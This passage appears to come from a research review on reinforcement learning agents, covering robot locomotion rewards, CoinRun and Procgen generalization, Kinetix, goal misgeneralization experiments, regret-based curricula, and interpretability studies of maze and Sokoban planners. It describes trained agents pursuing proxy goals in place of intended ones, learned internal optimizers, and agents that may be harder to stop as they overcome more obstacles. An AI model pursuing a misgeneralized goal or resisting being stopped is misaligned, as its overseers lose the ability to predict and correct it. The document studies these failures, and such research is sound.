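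The reward specified that last behaviour quite directly. During training, a separate network predicted where each swinging foot would land, and the reward fell if part of the sole would be unsupported. Yu and colleagues also rewarded human-like movement. When they removed the foothold reward and trained again, success in simulation dropped sharply. Researchers rarely change the reward while keeping the rest of the training the same, and this comparison shows that careful footwork depended heavily on a shaped reward term.

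Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) returned to the teacher-student method in *SOLO*. They penalized the student for reaching states where its action differed from the teacher's, so it also learned to avoid states where it couldn't copy the teacher well. The real robot succeeded in 69 of 70 trials on seven kinds of terrain, failing once on stepping stones, and walked 1.5 km outdoors in a single run.

### Who chooses where to go

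A person with a joystick set the robot's speed and direction throughout the 1.5 km run. ANYmal's commands came from an operator or from separate navigation software. The reliability of a long walk therefore depends partly on whoever chose the route, since a person can guide a robot around ground it might not manage. The trials on single obstacles are better evidence about the policy itself.

The policy's goal is to move the robot in the commanded direction without falling. It does this from many starting positions, on ground and with loads that it did not encounter in training, and sometimes with a damaged body. It also follows changes of command, but these were already part of training. Reaching the end of a trail takes both the robot and a person giving commands, much as the Rubik's cube system needed a separate solver to choose its moves.

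Lee and colleagues note that if someone commands their robot to walk off a cliff, it will. The robot has no cameras, so we can't infer from this example what it would do if it could detect the edge. A robot with cameras may depart from its command in small ways. For example, Yu and colleagues saw theirs turn away from areas that tall grass hid from its camera. Researchers could test how strongly such a policy prioritizes staying upright over obeying by commanding a simulated robot that sees the edge to walk over it, and varying the height of the drop.

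## Open benchmarks: how the training worlds decide what is learned

DeepMind never released XLand, and each robot project changed its reward, network and simulator together, so outsiders can rarely tell which change caused a behaviour. Small video games with public code let a researcher keep the reward and network the same, change only the training levels, and repeat a run in about a day on one graphics processor.

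### How many levels it takes

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun to measure how well agents generalize to new levels. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, past saws, chasms and moving enemies that kill on contact. The only reward is for collecting the coin. An algorithm generates each level, so the researchers could train an agent on 500 levels and test it on others from the same generator.

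They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and trained one group on a new level every episode, about two million levels in all. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. The table gives the percentage of levels in which the agent got the coin, averaged over five runs, for two network designs.

| Training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
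|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, the deeper network completed almost all of them but failed a third of new levels. Even its success rate on new levels overstates its skill, because in a later version of the game, an agent trained without seeing the screen still earned half of the maximum reward.

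Mazes needed more training levels. In a game where the agent sees only the nearby cells and has to remember the rest, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 68% of new ones, and it took 128,000 mazes to reach 99%. Other kinds of variation also help. Cobbe and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on a fixed set of 500 levels. Covering parts of the image with coloured rectangles improved performance on new levels, and making the agent's actions more random improved it most, since memorizing a sequence of jumps helps little when some of them go wrong.

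The team then built Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In many of the games, agents with more training levels also scored higher on those training levels. The researchers think a large set of levels works as a curriculum, because it contains enough easy levels to teach skills that help with hard ones.

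The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order. Every episode began on the same first level, and the agent moved on to the next only after completing the current one. Agents became competent over the first several levels and rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers shuffled the levels, the agents showed almost no general skill at the game.

### Random physics and hand-made tests

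Procgen's levels vary in layout, but the task within each game stays much the same. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman et al., 2024) also varies the task and the agent's body. A Kinetix level is a flat scene of circles and polygons, some joined by hinges, with motors and thrusters that the agent controls. The agent has to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping the green shape away from anything red. Under this same rule, different arrangements of shapes can produce a walking robot, a pinball table or a lunar lander.

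The agent earns 1 for success and −1 for touching red, plus a small bonus at each step,

bonus = κ (dₜ − dₜ₊₁),

where d is the distance between green and blue and κ is a constant that keeps the bonus small. Moving closer and then back again earns nothing overall, as with the Rubik's cube reward. The reward says nothing about how to use a motor.

A generator assembles scenes at random and throws out those whose goal is met when the agent does nothing. Many of the rest are impossible. To find scenes useful for training, the system regularly runs the agent in 12,288 random scenes, records its success rate p in each, and keeps the 1,024 with the highest *learnability*, p(1 − p). A scene the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one it solves nine times in ten scores 0.09, and one it never solves scores 0.

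Matthews and colleagues tested the agents on 74 human-designed levels. These levels are unlike typical random scenes, although the generator could in principle produce them. The agent sees the position, mass and friction of every shape, so it has no hidden properties to discover. The tests therefore measure zero-shot generalization rather than the kind of adaptation AdA learned.

After 5 billion steps, agents solved most of the small hand-made levels and a smaller share of the medium ones, but improved slowly and unevenly on the large ones. Agents trained on randomly drawn scenes did worse at every size, and on the large levels they did worse than choosing actions at random. The two groups differed only in how their training scenes were chosen, which made a large difference, as it had in XLand. The best selection method seems to depend on the domain. Prioritized level replay helped AdA but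 did no better than random drawing in Kinetix.

The researchers also tested whether an agent could move an unfamiliar body to a target. They put the target, a blue shape, out of reach at the top of the scene at a random horizontal position, and measured whether the agent moved its body underneath. With random actions, the body's position was unrelated to the target's. The trained agent followed the target closely with a car and with a thruster-driven body, less closely with a snake, and only loosely with 2,000 randomly assembled bodies. The distance bonus rewards this behaviour directly, but nobody specified which motors move which body.

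In one hand-made level, a car has to back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap, but the bonus penalizes backing away. An agent trained only on this level never reached the target in a billion steps. The general agent, which had never seen the level, succeeded in about 5% of attempts, and reliably after a little more training. Matthews and colleagues stress that this happened on only two of the 74 levels, and in this case they had trained the general agent only once. Still, the result suggests how variety can make up for a misleading reward. Practice on other scenes had given the agent an occasional success, which the outcome reward could then reinforce.

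### When the coin moves

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, in both training and testing. A policy that heads for the coin and a policy that heads right earn the same reward on every level, so the scores above don't show which one an agent learned.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) separated the two in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels, far more than an agent needs to cope with new layouts, and then moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared chasms, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, which is a clear case of goal misgeneralization.

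The success rate alone can make this failure look like mediocre coin-collecting. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on preventing the failure, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The baseline scores this high because an agent that runs right often runs into the coin. The standard agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

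Langosco and colleagues then trained agents that differed only in how often the coin appeared in a random place during training. Randomizing it in 2% of the levels greatly reduced the share of test levels in which the agent reached the end without the coin, and randomizing more levels reduced it further. The incentive for this change was small. If an agent that ignores the coin still collects it by accident in about 55% of the randomized levels, it loses 45% of 2%, or less than 1%, of the available reward.

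In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different kind of variety, spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level. The trained agent collected coins anywhere in the level, including where it had never seen one. This fits Shah's earlier rule of thumb that a feature has to vary in training, and here a narrow range was enough.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. These agents also relied on location until the region was quite large, possibly because a mouse that runs to the corner and searches there will usually find the cheese if the region is small.

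In both games the reward was correct throughout and rewarded nothing except the outcome. The choice of levels determined which outcome the agents pursued.

### What the agents pursued instead

An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level might be heading right or heading for the wall that marks the end. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going right.

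In the same run, the *critic*, the part of the network that predicts future reward during training, had learned a different stand-in for the coin than the policy had. Its predictions were highest just before the wall, and across 950 images they did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. If the policy had followed these predictions, it would have stopped at the wall or turned back, so a researcher who examined only the critic would have misjudged where the agent would go.

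In another game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Each chest uses up a key, and the agent earns reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only show how many keys it holds. Rewarding only the outcome had taught the agent to pursue a useful intermediate step, and it kept pursuing that step where it no longer helped.

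Some tests have no single right answer. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, so whether this counts as a mistake depends on what the designers intended.

To tell a wrong target from a lack of skill, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path τ. One averages over possible goals and gives the path a probability p_agent(τ). The other averages over simple rules that react to whatever is directly ahead, and gives p_device(τ). An agent has misgeneralized its goal if its reward is low in the new conditions and, on average,

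p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

They tested this on paths across a small grid. When a path led efficiently to where the goal used to be, the calculation gave a probability above 99.9% that it was goal-directed. When a path followed one memorized route and wandered at random elsewhere, the probability was about 7%. Hand-written rules produced these paths, so the result tests the formula, not a trained network. The calculation also quickly becomes too large as environments get more complex, and according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the definition never formally states what counts as low reward.

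### Choosing levels by regret

Adding random coins works if the designers know that the coin's position matters. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a method that doesn't require them to guess. It chooses training levels by *regret*, the shortfall that AdA's curriculum only approximated:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

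where θ is the level and the maximum is over all policies π′.

Suppose the best policy earns 1 in every maze, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner earns 1 in those mazes and at worst 0 in the rest, so its average is at least 0.99. If training can end with any policy whose average is within 0.02 of the best, it can end with this one. If the cheese is then somewhere else in every maze, the mouse could earn nothing.

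Its regret, however, is 0 in the ordinary mazes and 1 in the unusual ones, where the cheese is outside the corner. An opponent that picks the levels with the highest regret will keep presenting the unusual mazes until running to the corner no longer earns reward. The goal of this training is the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which the researchers call the *minimax expected regret* objective.

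They prove that this protects against goal misgeneralization. If the policy can see which level it is in, some policy has zero regret in every level. A policy whose worst regret is within ε of the minimum therefore falls at most ε short of the best possible return in every level, and in any mixture of levels it later meets. Ordinary training gives no such guarantee when the share of unusual levels is at or below ε, though the theorem shows only that it can fail. In CoinRun, ordinary training with 2% unusual levels avoided most of the misgeneralization.

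The proof for regret assumes that the simulator can produce the unusual levels and that the reward is correct in them. It therefore doesn't cover the case where no generator ever moves the coin. If the agent sees only part of its situation, the guarantee must also allow for regret that no policy can avoid.

The optimal score is also usually unknown, so practical methods must estimate regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that, in grid games, regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralization better than training on a fixed random distribution. They still failed in some cases, though the more advanced methods failed less often. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) also mentions that the estimates may favour tasks that are too hard.

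Learnability, which worked best in Kinetix, avoids impossible tasks but could also discard the tasks that would correct a wrong goal. A mouse that always runs to the corner never finds cheese in the far left of the maze. Its success rate p there is 0, so p(1 − p) is 0, and the curriculum discards those mazes. The filter in the first XLand, which also required some success, might do the same. Success rates alone can't distinguish an impossible level from one the agent fails because it has the wrong target. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody has studied learnability as a defence against goal misgeneralization.

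### Earlier training and later goals

Most of the agents in these experiments had one stage of training. Many current systems have several, and the earlier stages can affect what the agent pursues later. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had a single goal, and the other 96 had one goal for 3 million steps and then another for 3 million more.

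Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes that were new to it, for 100 episodes per pair. Its training had never required it to choose between two objects, so it could have chosen erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score and predicted the agent's choices with

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

If A scores one point more than B, for instance, the formula predicts that the agent will reach A first about 73% of the time. For pairs not used to fit the scores, it correctly predicted the more frequent choice about 90% of the time. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among objects, even though they had never been rewarded for choosing one of these objects over another.

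Those preferences depended on the whole training history. An agent trained on a second goal that shared nothing with its first still favoured features of the first. When the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new features. Reversing the order of the goals could change the final preferences considerably.

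Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, whereas the mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines followed colour. The networks and images differed, so neither result supports a general rule about which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young also fitted a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, and it did well on kinds of history they had not used to fit it. Their experiments used 8-by-8 mazes, and they knew everything the agents had trained on.

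Agents built on a pretrained language model have already learned a great deal before they enter their training worlds. DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in 2025, is built on its Gemini model and follows instructions in commercial video games and in worlds generated by another model. Gemini had already trained on an enormous amount of human-made material, and SIMA 2 also learned from recordings of people playing. If it carries out an instruction in a game it has never played, it may have learned from text that trees provide wood and from the recordings how to approach one, so its success doesn't show how much reinforcement learning added.

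To measure what that stage of training contributes, researchers would have to test the system on the same tasks before and after it, with everything else unchanged. Even a large gain would not show where the behaviour came from. In Kinetix, a 5% success rate on the car's jump was enough for further training to make the jump reliable. That 5% must have come from practice on random scenes, because the agent began with random weights. In SIMA 2, a similar first success could come from anything in Gemini's training data.

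## Looking inside trained agents for goals and plans

Langosco and colleagues had to move the cheese to find out what their mouse was pursuing. If they could have read the target from the network itself, they would not have had to guess which object to move. Researchers have looked for goals and plans inside several trained agents and learned most from small networks that solve mazes and puzzles.

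### Reading information and showing that the network uses it

A probe can read a fact from a network's activity even if the network doesn't use that fact. For example, an agent's memory may reveal how long an episode has lasted, because every step leaves a trace, even if none of the agent's choices depend on the time. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activity that carries it and check that the agent's behaviour changes to match.

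Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, built this into a definition. A *plan* is a sequence of future actions, and a network *causally represents* its plan if a simple model m satisfies

aₖ ≈ m(zₜ, sₖ),

where zₜ is the network's activity now, sₖ is a possible later state of the game and aₖ is the action the agent takes there. The match has to hold on average in ordinary play. It also has to survive editing, so when researchers change zₜ to make m give a different plan, the agent must carry out the new one.

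### A map of the XLand agent's activity

Stooke and colleagues examined their agent's network without editing it. They recorded the activity of three parts of the network over 30,000 episodes, then grouped similar records with a *Kohonen network*. This method starts with a disc of points, each holding one typical pattern of activity. For every record, it finds the point with the closest pattern and shifts that pattern slightly towards the record. It also shifts the patterns of neighbouring points by smaller amounts, so similar states of the agent end up close together on the disc.

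The researchers then marked each record with facts from the simulator, such as whether the agent was holding an object. If most records at one point share a property, a new record that lands there probably has it too. They scored these guesses by

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of "yes" cases right + share of "no" cases right),

so that always answering "no" scores 50% however rare the property is. They counted a property as represented if the score reached 80%.

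By this standard, the network represented whether the agent was in a rewarding state, although the policy never receives the reward. It did not represent the state of every relation in the goal, including those in options the agent was not pursuing. Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agent attends mainly to what matters for its current option. This negative result is weaker than the positive one, because getting every relation right at once is hard. A network that judged each of six relations correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all six right only 53% of the time.

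When a goal had several options, the network predicted at least as much reward for the whole goal as for its best option about 90% of the time.

The network learned much of this directly from the simulator's labels for relations such as "near" and from penalties for inconsistent predictions. Training also pulled the network's own prediction of future reward towards a second prediction that, unlike the first, had access to the last reward. The map therefore can't show what training on reward alone would have produced. It also can't distinguish search from learned responses, because an agent that had simply learned to stop once it met its goal would also need to recognize rewarding states.

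### The mouse and the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) edited a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a simulated mouse to cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. The researchers placed the cheese elsewhere in about 5,000 mazes where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner.

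The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would, and one was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. This distance mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps along the path. A mouse that compared routes would have no reason to use distance through walls, so this suggests that the sight of nearby cheese attracts it.

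The network processes the maze in *channels*, grids of numbers that each cover the whole image. About halfway through, it has 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers. In 11 of them, high values appeared where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues replaced the contents of these 11 channels with those from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry some other information.

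In another test, the researchers raised just one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage, and the mouse often headed for the matching spot in the maze. They measured this by

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where each p is the probability of the correct move at one step of the direct path to the chosen spot. The average over all squares in small mazes was 0.647 with one edited number, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track it. The edits had less effect on spots far from the mouse's usual route to the corner.

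This is good causal evidence that the network uses a representation of the cheese's location, but it is not evidence of search. Mini and colleagues describe the network as pursuing several goals depending on context, although learned attractions to nearby cheese and to the corner would fit their results equally well. Their tests concern the target and not the route, so they don't show whether the network works out a path before it moves.

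### Reading plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a good game for studying plans because one careless move can make a puzzle unsolvable. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid of walls and can't pull them back. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a recurrent network that runs its layers several times before each move. It has no built-in planner or model of the rules, but it solves more levels when researchers make it wait a few steps before its first move. We would expect this if the network used the extra time to plan, though other mechanisms could have the same effect.

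Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored for that square. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so the network had already done most of the computation needed for the predictions.

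The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a corridor where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Over the next few rounds of computation, they changed to a longer route that avoided the corridor. When the agent had to wait for five steps, the arrows gradually matched its later moves more closely.

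### Changing the plans

Bush and colleagues then rewrote the arrows. If g is the list of 32 numbers for a square and w holds the probe's weights for the answer they wanted, the edit is

g′ = g + w.

The researchers used levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They wrote "never" along the short route and, at the start of the long route, the direction it takes. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with the weights of untrained probes.

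| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's path, trained probe | Box's path, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent's arrows clearly guide its behaviour. Each column covers 200 levels, but these are rotations and reflections of only 25 simple designs. The edits also closed off the whole short route, so they don't show that anyone could rewrite a plan in a hard puzzle.

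Taufeeque and colleagues tried this on difficult levels with their own DRC network. They made the smallest change to the network's activity that would raise the probe's score for the chosen answer to a set level. The table compares how well each probe read the network (100 is perfect) with how often edits made with that probe changed the agent's action.

| What the probe predicts | Reading score | Edits that worked | Edits that worked in the best of three directions |
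|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box was fairly accurate, but using it to edit the network hardly changed what the agent did. Decoding information from a network is therefore not enough to show that the agent uses it. The network seems to act mostly on its plan for the boxes.

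Many of the failed box edits would have made the agent push a box somewhere it would get stuck, and the agent tended not to carry them out. The last column therefore counts an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. Once the edits stopped, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. This looks like recovery from interference inside the network, although the edits changed only one square at a time and may have left the rest of the original plan in place.

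### Walking in circles to think

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. Most circles begin within the first five steps of a level, and the agent's plan improves faster during them than at other times. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.

To test whether the circling was deliberate, they trained new networks that could also stand still, with a smaller penalty than for moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more the agent stood still instead of circling, while the total number of steps spent on both stayed about the same. Training on outcome reward had favored behavior that gave the agent time to compute. This resembles reading the sign in the ten-box example, except that a Sokoban player sees the whole board and gains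 no new information by waiting.

The agent received 10 points for solving the level, 1 point for each box it placed on a target, and −1 for each box it removed from one. The reward therefore encouraged progress with the boxes as well as solving the level, but no term directly rewarded planning or pausing.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) thought, with low confidence, that the network does not *search*, by which they meant producing several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. They couldn't find a representation of a plan's value in the network. Some of the same researchers then examined the weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) and identified 59 of the network's 96 channels as *path channels*, most of which represent a single direction. A high value at a square means that a box or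 the agent will move in that direction from there.

Erasing what the path channels carried over from one step to the next lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Editing the path channels controlled the agent's own movement better than editing through probes, with a success rate of 53.2% compared with 20.7%. For boxes, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%, a difference within the margin of error.

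They found that the network builds a plan in four overlapping processes:

1. **Starting.** The sight of a box or target raises the values in path channels at nearby squares.
2. **Extending.** If "right" is active at a square, the weights activate it at the next square to the right. Routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.
3. **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along a blocked route and weaken it, so that another route can take over.
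4. **Choosing.** Different directions at the same square suppress each other, and the strongest wins. When the researchers removed the weights between "down" and "right" in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

The second process captures how a move changes a box's position, which is part of a model of the game. Nobody trained the network to predict this. The researchers found the main components in four other networks they trained separately.

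They conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimizer*, a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization* for an optimizer that arises through training. The evidence for search is strong in some respects, since the network develops competing routes, abandons those that fail and acts on the one that remains. But it doesn't appear to compare the lengths of complete routes. It favors short ones because they connect a box to a target sooner. Whether this counts as optimizing depends on whether a search must explicitly score each candidate.

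A network trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers made its route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, so it is not a collection of stored reactions to familiar boards. Its design helps with larger boards because it applies the same weights at every square and keeps a grid that matches the board. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network of a different design, but write that it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

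### The Adaptive Agent and the robot hand

There appears to be no comparable study of AdA or OpenAI's robot hand. Akkaya and colleagues read the cube's size from their policy's memory, but they didn't edit the stored size or look for plans. DeepMind's evidence about AdA covers its scores and behaviour. Either network would be harder to read than a Sokoban-playing network, since neither has an internal grid that lines up with a board.

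The swapping test used on the mouse could still work on AdA without such a grid. In *Wrong Pair Disappears*, AdA learns in early trials which objects destroy each other. Researchers could run two episodes in the same world with different hidden rules, then replace AdA's memory partway through one episode with its memory from the other. If AdA then avoided the pair that had failed in the episode the memory came from, its choices would depend on what its memory recorded about the rules. To find out whether AdA also plans a sequence of steps, researchers would have to find the later steps in its activity before it takes them, as the Sokoban researchers did.

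## The argument from these results to selected steering

The case for selected steering combines what designers rewarded, what the agents did, and what changed when researchers altered the training. It has five premises:

1. Training rewarded outcomes and left the methods open.
2. The agents reached those outcomes in new conditions by exploring, correcting mistakes and working around obstacles.
3. The breadth of the training explains these abilities, and built-in structure does not.
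4. An agent that behaves like this steers, whatever goes on inside it.
5. The same selection will act on more capable systems.

The first four premises would establish that rewarding outcomes on varied tasks selected for steering in these agents. The last extends the conclusion to other systems. Most of the premises need rewording to avoid the objections to them.

### Did training reward outcomes?

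Many of the reward functions also rewarded particular ways of acting. One reason, according to Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, is that people who write reward functions often mix what they want with their beliefs about how to get it. For example, the reward for the walking robot ANYmal included a foot-clearance term because its designers expected lifting the feet to help the robot walk, not because they wanted this for its own sake.

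A shaped reward term weakens the argument less if it leaves the best policy almost unchanged. The distance term in the Rubik's cube reward mainly helped the hand to learn, because moving the cube back and forth earned nothing. The clearance term in the walking robots' reward, however, rewards high steps even where lower ones would work as well. Walking robots are therefore good evidence only for behaviour that no term rewards directly, such as the wide thigh swings of the robot that had lost its lower legs. This restriction doesn't apply to the puck-pushing arm, the CoinRun agents or the Adaptive Agent (AdA), because their rewards depended only on the result.

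An agent can learn to pursue a method as a goal even when the reward doesn't include it. The agent rewarded only for opening chests still went out of its way to collect useless keys.

Self reward-play raises a different problem for XLand. It may have taught the early generations to disturb objects, but it can't have taught them to stop, since an agent trained this way does best by undoing its goal as soon as it has met it. In the episode with the three cubes, the shuffling may come from self reward-play, but leaving the cubes in place afterwards more likely comes from the ordinary reward of later generations. AdA doesn't have this problem, since DeepMind trained it without self reward-play.

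Distillation also complicates the argument, because a student learns some of its behaviour by imitation. The final XLand agent and AdA copied their teachers only for a small early part of their training. After that, reward could remove a copied habit that lowered the score, though one that did not affect the score might survive. The teachers had also learned from reward, so distillation mostly makes it harder to tell when a habit arose. The problem is greater for ANYmal, whose student learned only by copying.

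### How new were the new conditions?

Stooke and colleagues varied XLand's layouts, lighting, goals and co-players but kept its controls and physics the same, even in the hand-written tests. A critic can therefore fairly say that the agents faced new arrangements of a familiar environment.

The failures support the critic, because the agents coped with new conditions mainly where training had varied the relevant feature. XLand's agent fell into chasms after training in worlds where nothing could trap it. AdA could not bring together two objects that vanished when touched, a situation its generator rarely produced. The CoinRun agents ignored the coin when it was moved, because in training it had always been in the same place.

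The robots went further beyond their training, since real hands and real mud differ from a simulator in ways that nobody modelled. But where researchers measured how far they went, the distance was modest. The humanoid in *SSR* usually managed a gap and a platform that were each an eighth larger than the largest in training. The published accounts of bigger departures, such as the rubber glove, the locked knee and the slab that became a ramp, give demonstrations without success rates.

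The evidence for the abilities the premise lists is therefore uneven. Exploration has the best quantitative evidence, because DeepMind measured AdA's improvement over repeated trials on 1,000 generated tasks. Correction has some support from the robot hand, which usually turned back a face it had turned by mistake. The evidence for finding an unusual way around an obstacle is mostly single episodes.

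These objections still allow a weaker premise, that the agents reliably reached outcomes across the kinds of variation they trained on and somewhat beyond. Even this rules out a fixed routine, because the test layouts and hidden rules were new.

### Breadth or built-in structure?

XLand's goal-attention module may explain much of the agent's switching between options, but it doesn't explain everything. Agents kept about half their performance when DeepMind removed both the module and population-based training, but only about a third when it removed the automatic choice of tasks. AdA had no such module and still learned to explore.

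These figures don't show that breadth was the cause. Without automatic task selection, an agent trains on a broader range of tasks, drawn from everything the generator can produce, but learns less. A broad supply of tasks helped when combined with a procedure for finding the ones the agent could learn from. Designers supplied that procedure too. It determines which successes the reward can reinforce, though it doesn't tell the agent how to act in any task.

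CoinRun is a cleaner test of breadth, because the researchers varied only the number of training levels, keeping the network and reward the same. Adding levels took agents from frequent failure on new levels to near-perfect play. The nearest equivalent for adaptation is DeepMind's comparison of two task pools, in which AdA-style networks did better on held-out tasks after training on the larger pool.

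Training on a wide range of tasks can't make up for a network that is unable to use that range. A plain recurrent network failed to adapt in XLand 2.0, and another did badly in the *LocoFormer* tests, where a network with a long memory did well. If memory and varied tasks are both necessary, neither explains the result alone. The premise should therefore be that the range and choice of training tasks largely determine whether a network with a suitable memory learns a general skill or habits that suit its training levels.

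### Do thermostats steer too?

Systems that steer differ in how many disturbances they can overcome, so calling a trained agent a steering system can be informative even if a thermostat is one too. A thermostat can deal with a cold night or a slightly open window, but only by running the heater. If someone unplugs the heater, the house gets cold. A person could plug it in again, light a fire or put a blanket over the window.

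The trained agents fall between these cases, and where they fall changed with training. In hide and seek, the fourth-generation XLand agent stood still once it saw its co-player, even as the co-player moved away. The fifth-generation agent kept following. Both could reach the rewarded state, but the later agent could also maintain it when its opponent moved.

A thermostat and an agent can both be called steering systems, but one may be harder to stop than the other. Unplugging the heater defeats a thermostat, whereas blocking one route may not stop an agent that has several. For anyone trying to prevent an outcome, the useful measurement is therefore the range of obstacles that each system can overcome.

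### Are the agents bundles of heuristics?

Another objection is that the agents have many separate habits and are not pursuing an outcome. Stooke and colleagues describe the XLand agent's behaviours as generally useful instead of ideal for any particular task. For instance, the agent tags a player who is holding an object that matters to the agent's goal, whatever that player intends. The tag sends the player back to its starting position, which undoes the player's help if it was carrying the object to where the agent needed it.

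Tagging the other player looks like a crude habit, but the agent can't see that player's goal, so tagging may be its best guess about how to treat a stranger. Longer episodes with a co-player that keeps delivering the object could distinguish these explanations. The agent should stop tagging if it uses this evidence, and continue if tagging is a fixed habit.

Research on the internals of networks doesn't support a single answer. The maze-solving mouse may have little more than two attractions, one to nearby cheese and one to the corner, while the Sokoban network forms plans and then follows them.

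The usual reply to this objection is that effects depend on behaviour. Someone who wants to keep an XLand agent away from the purple pyramid has the same problem whether the agent planned to build a ramp or threw slabs around until one landed well. This reply holds in conditions where researchers have watched the agent. In other conditions the mechanism matters, because a habit tied to a cue fails when the cue no longer predicts the outcome. An agent that had planned its first ramp should have a better chance of building another, but the XLand agent did not build a second ramp. Steering can therefore describe behaviour over a tested range, but predicting behaviour outside that range requires some idea of the mechanism.

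### Do the agents pursue reward?

A well-known argument in AI safety holds that training an agent on reward doesn't necessarily make it want reward. On this view, reward changes the network's weights to strengthen whatever led to it, and the agent doesn't have to represent reward or seek it. XLand's agent is a good example, since its policy never received the reward as an input.

Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. In ordinary CoinRun levels, that includes reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end, so the fact that training selected for high reward doesn't establish what the agent pursues.

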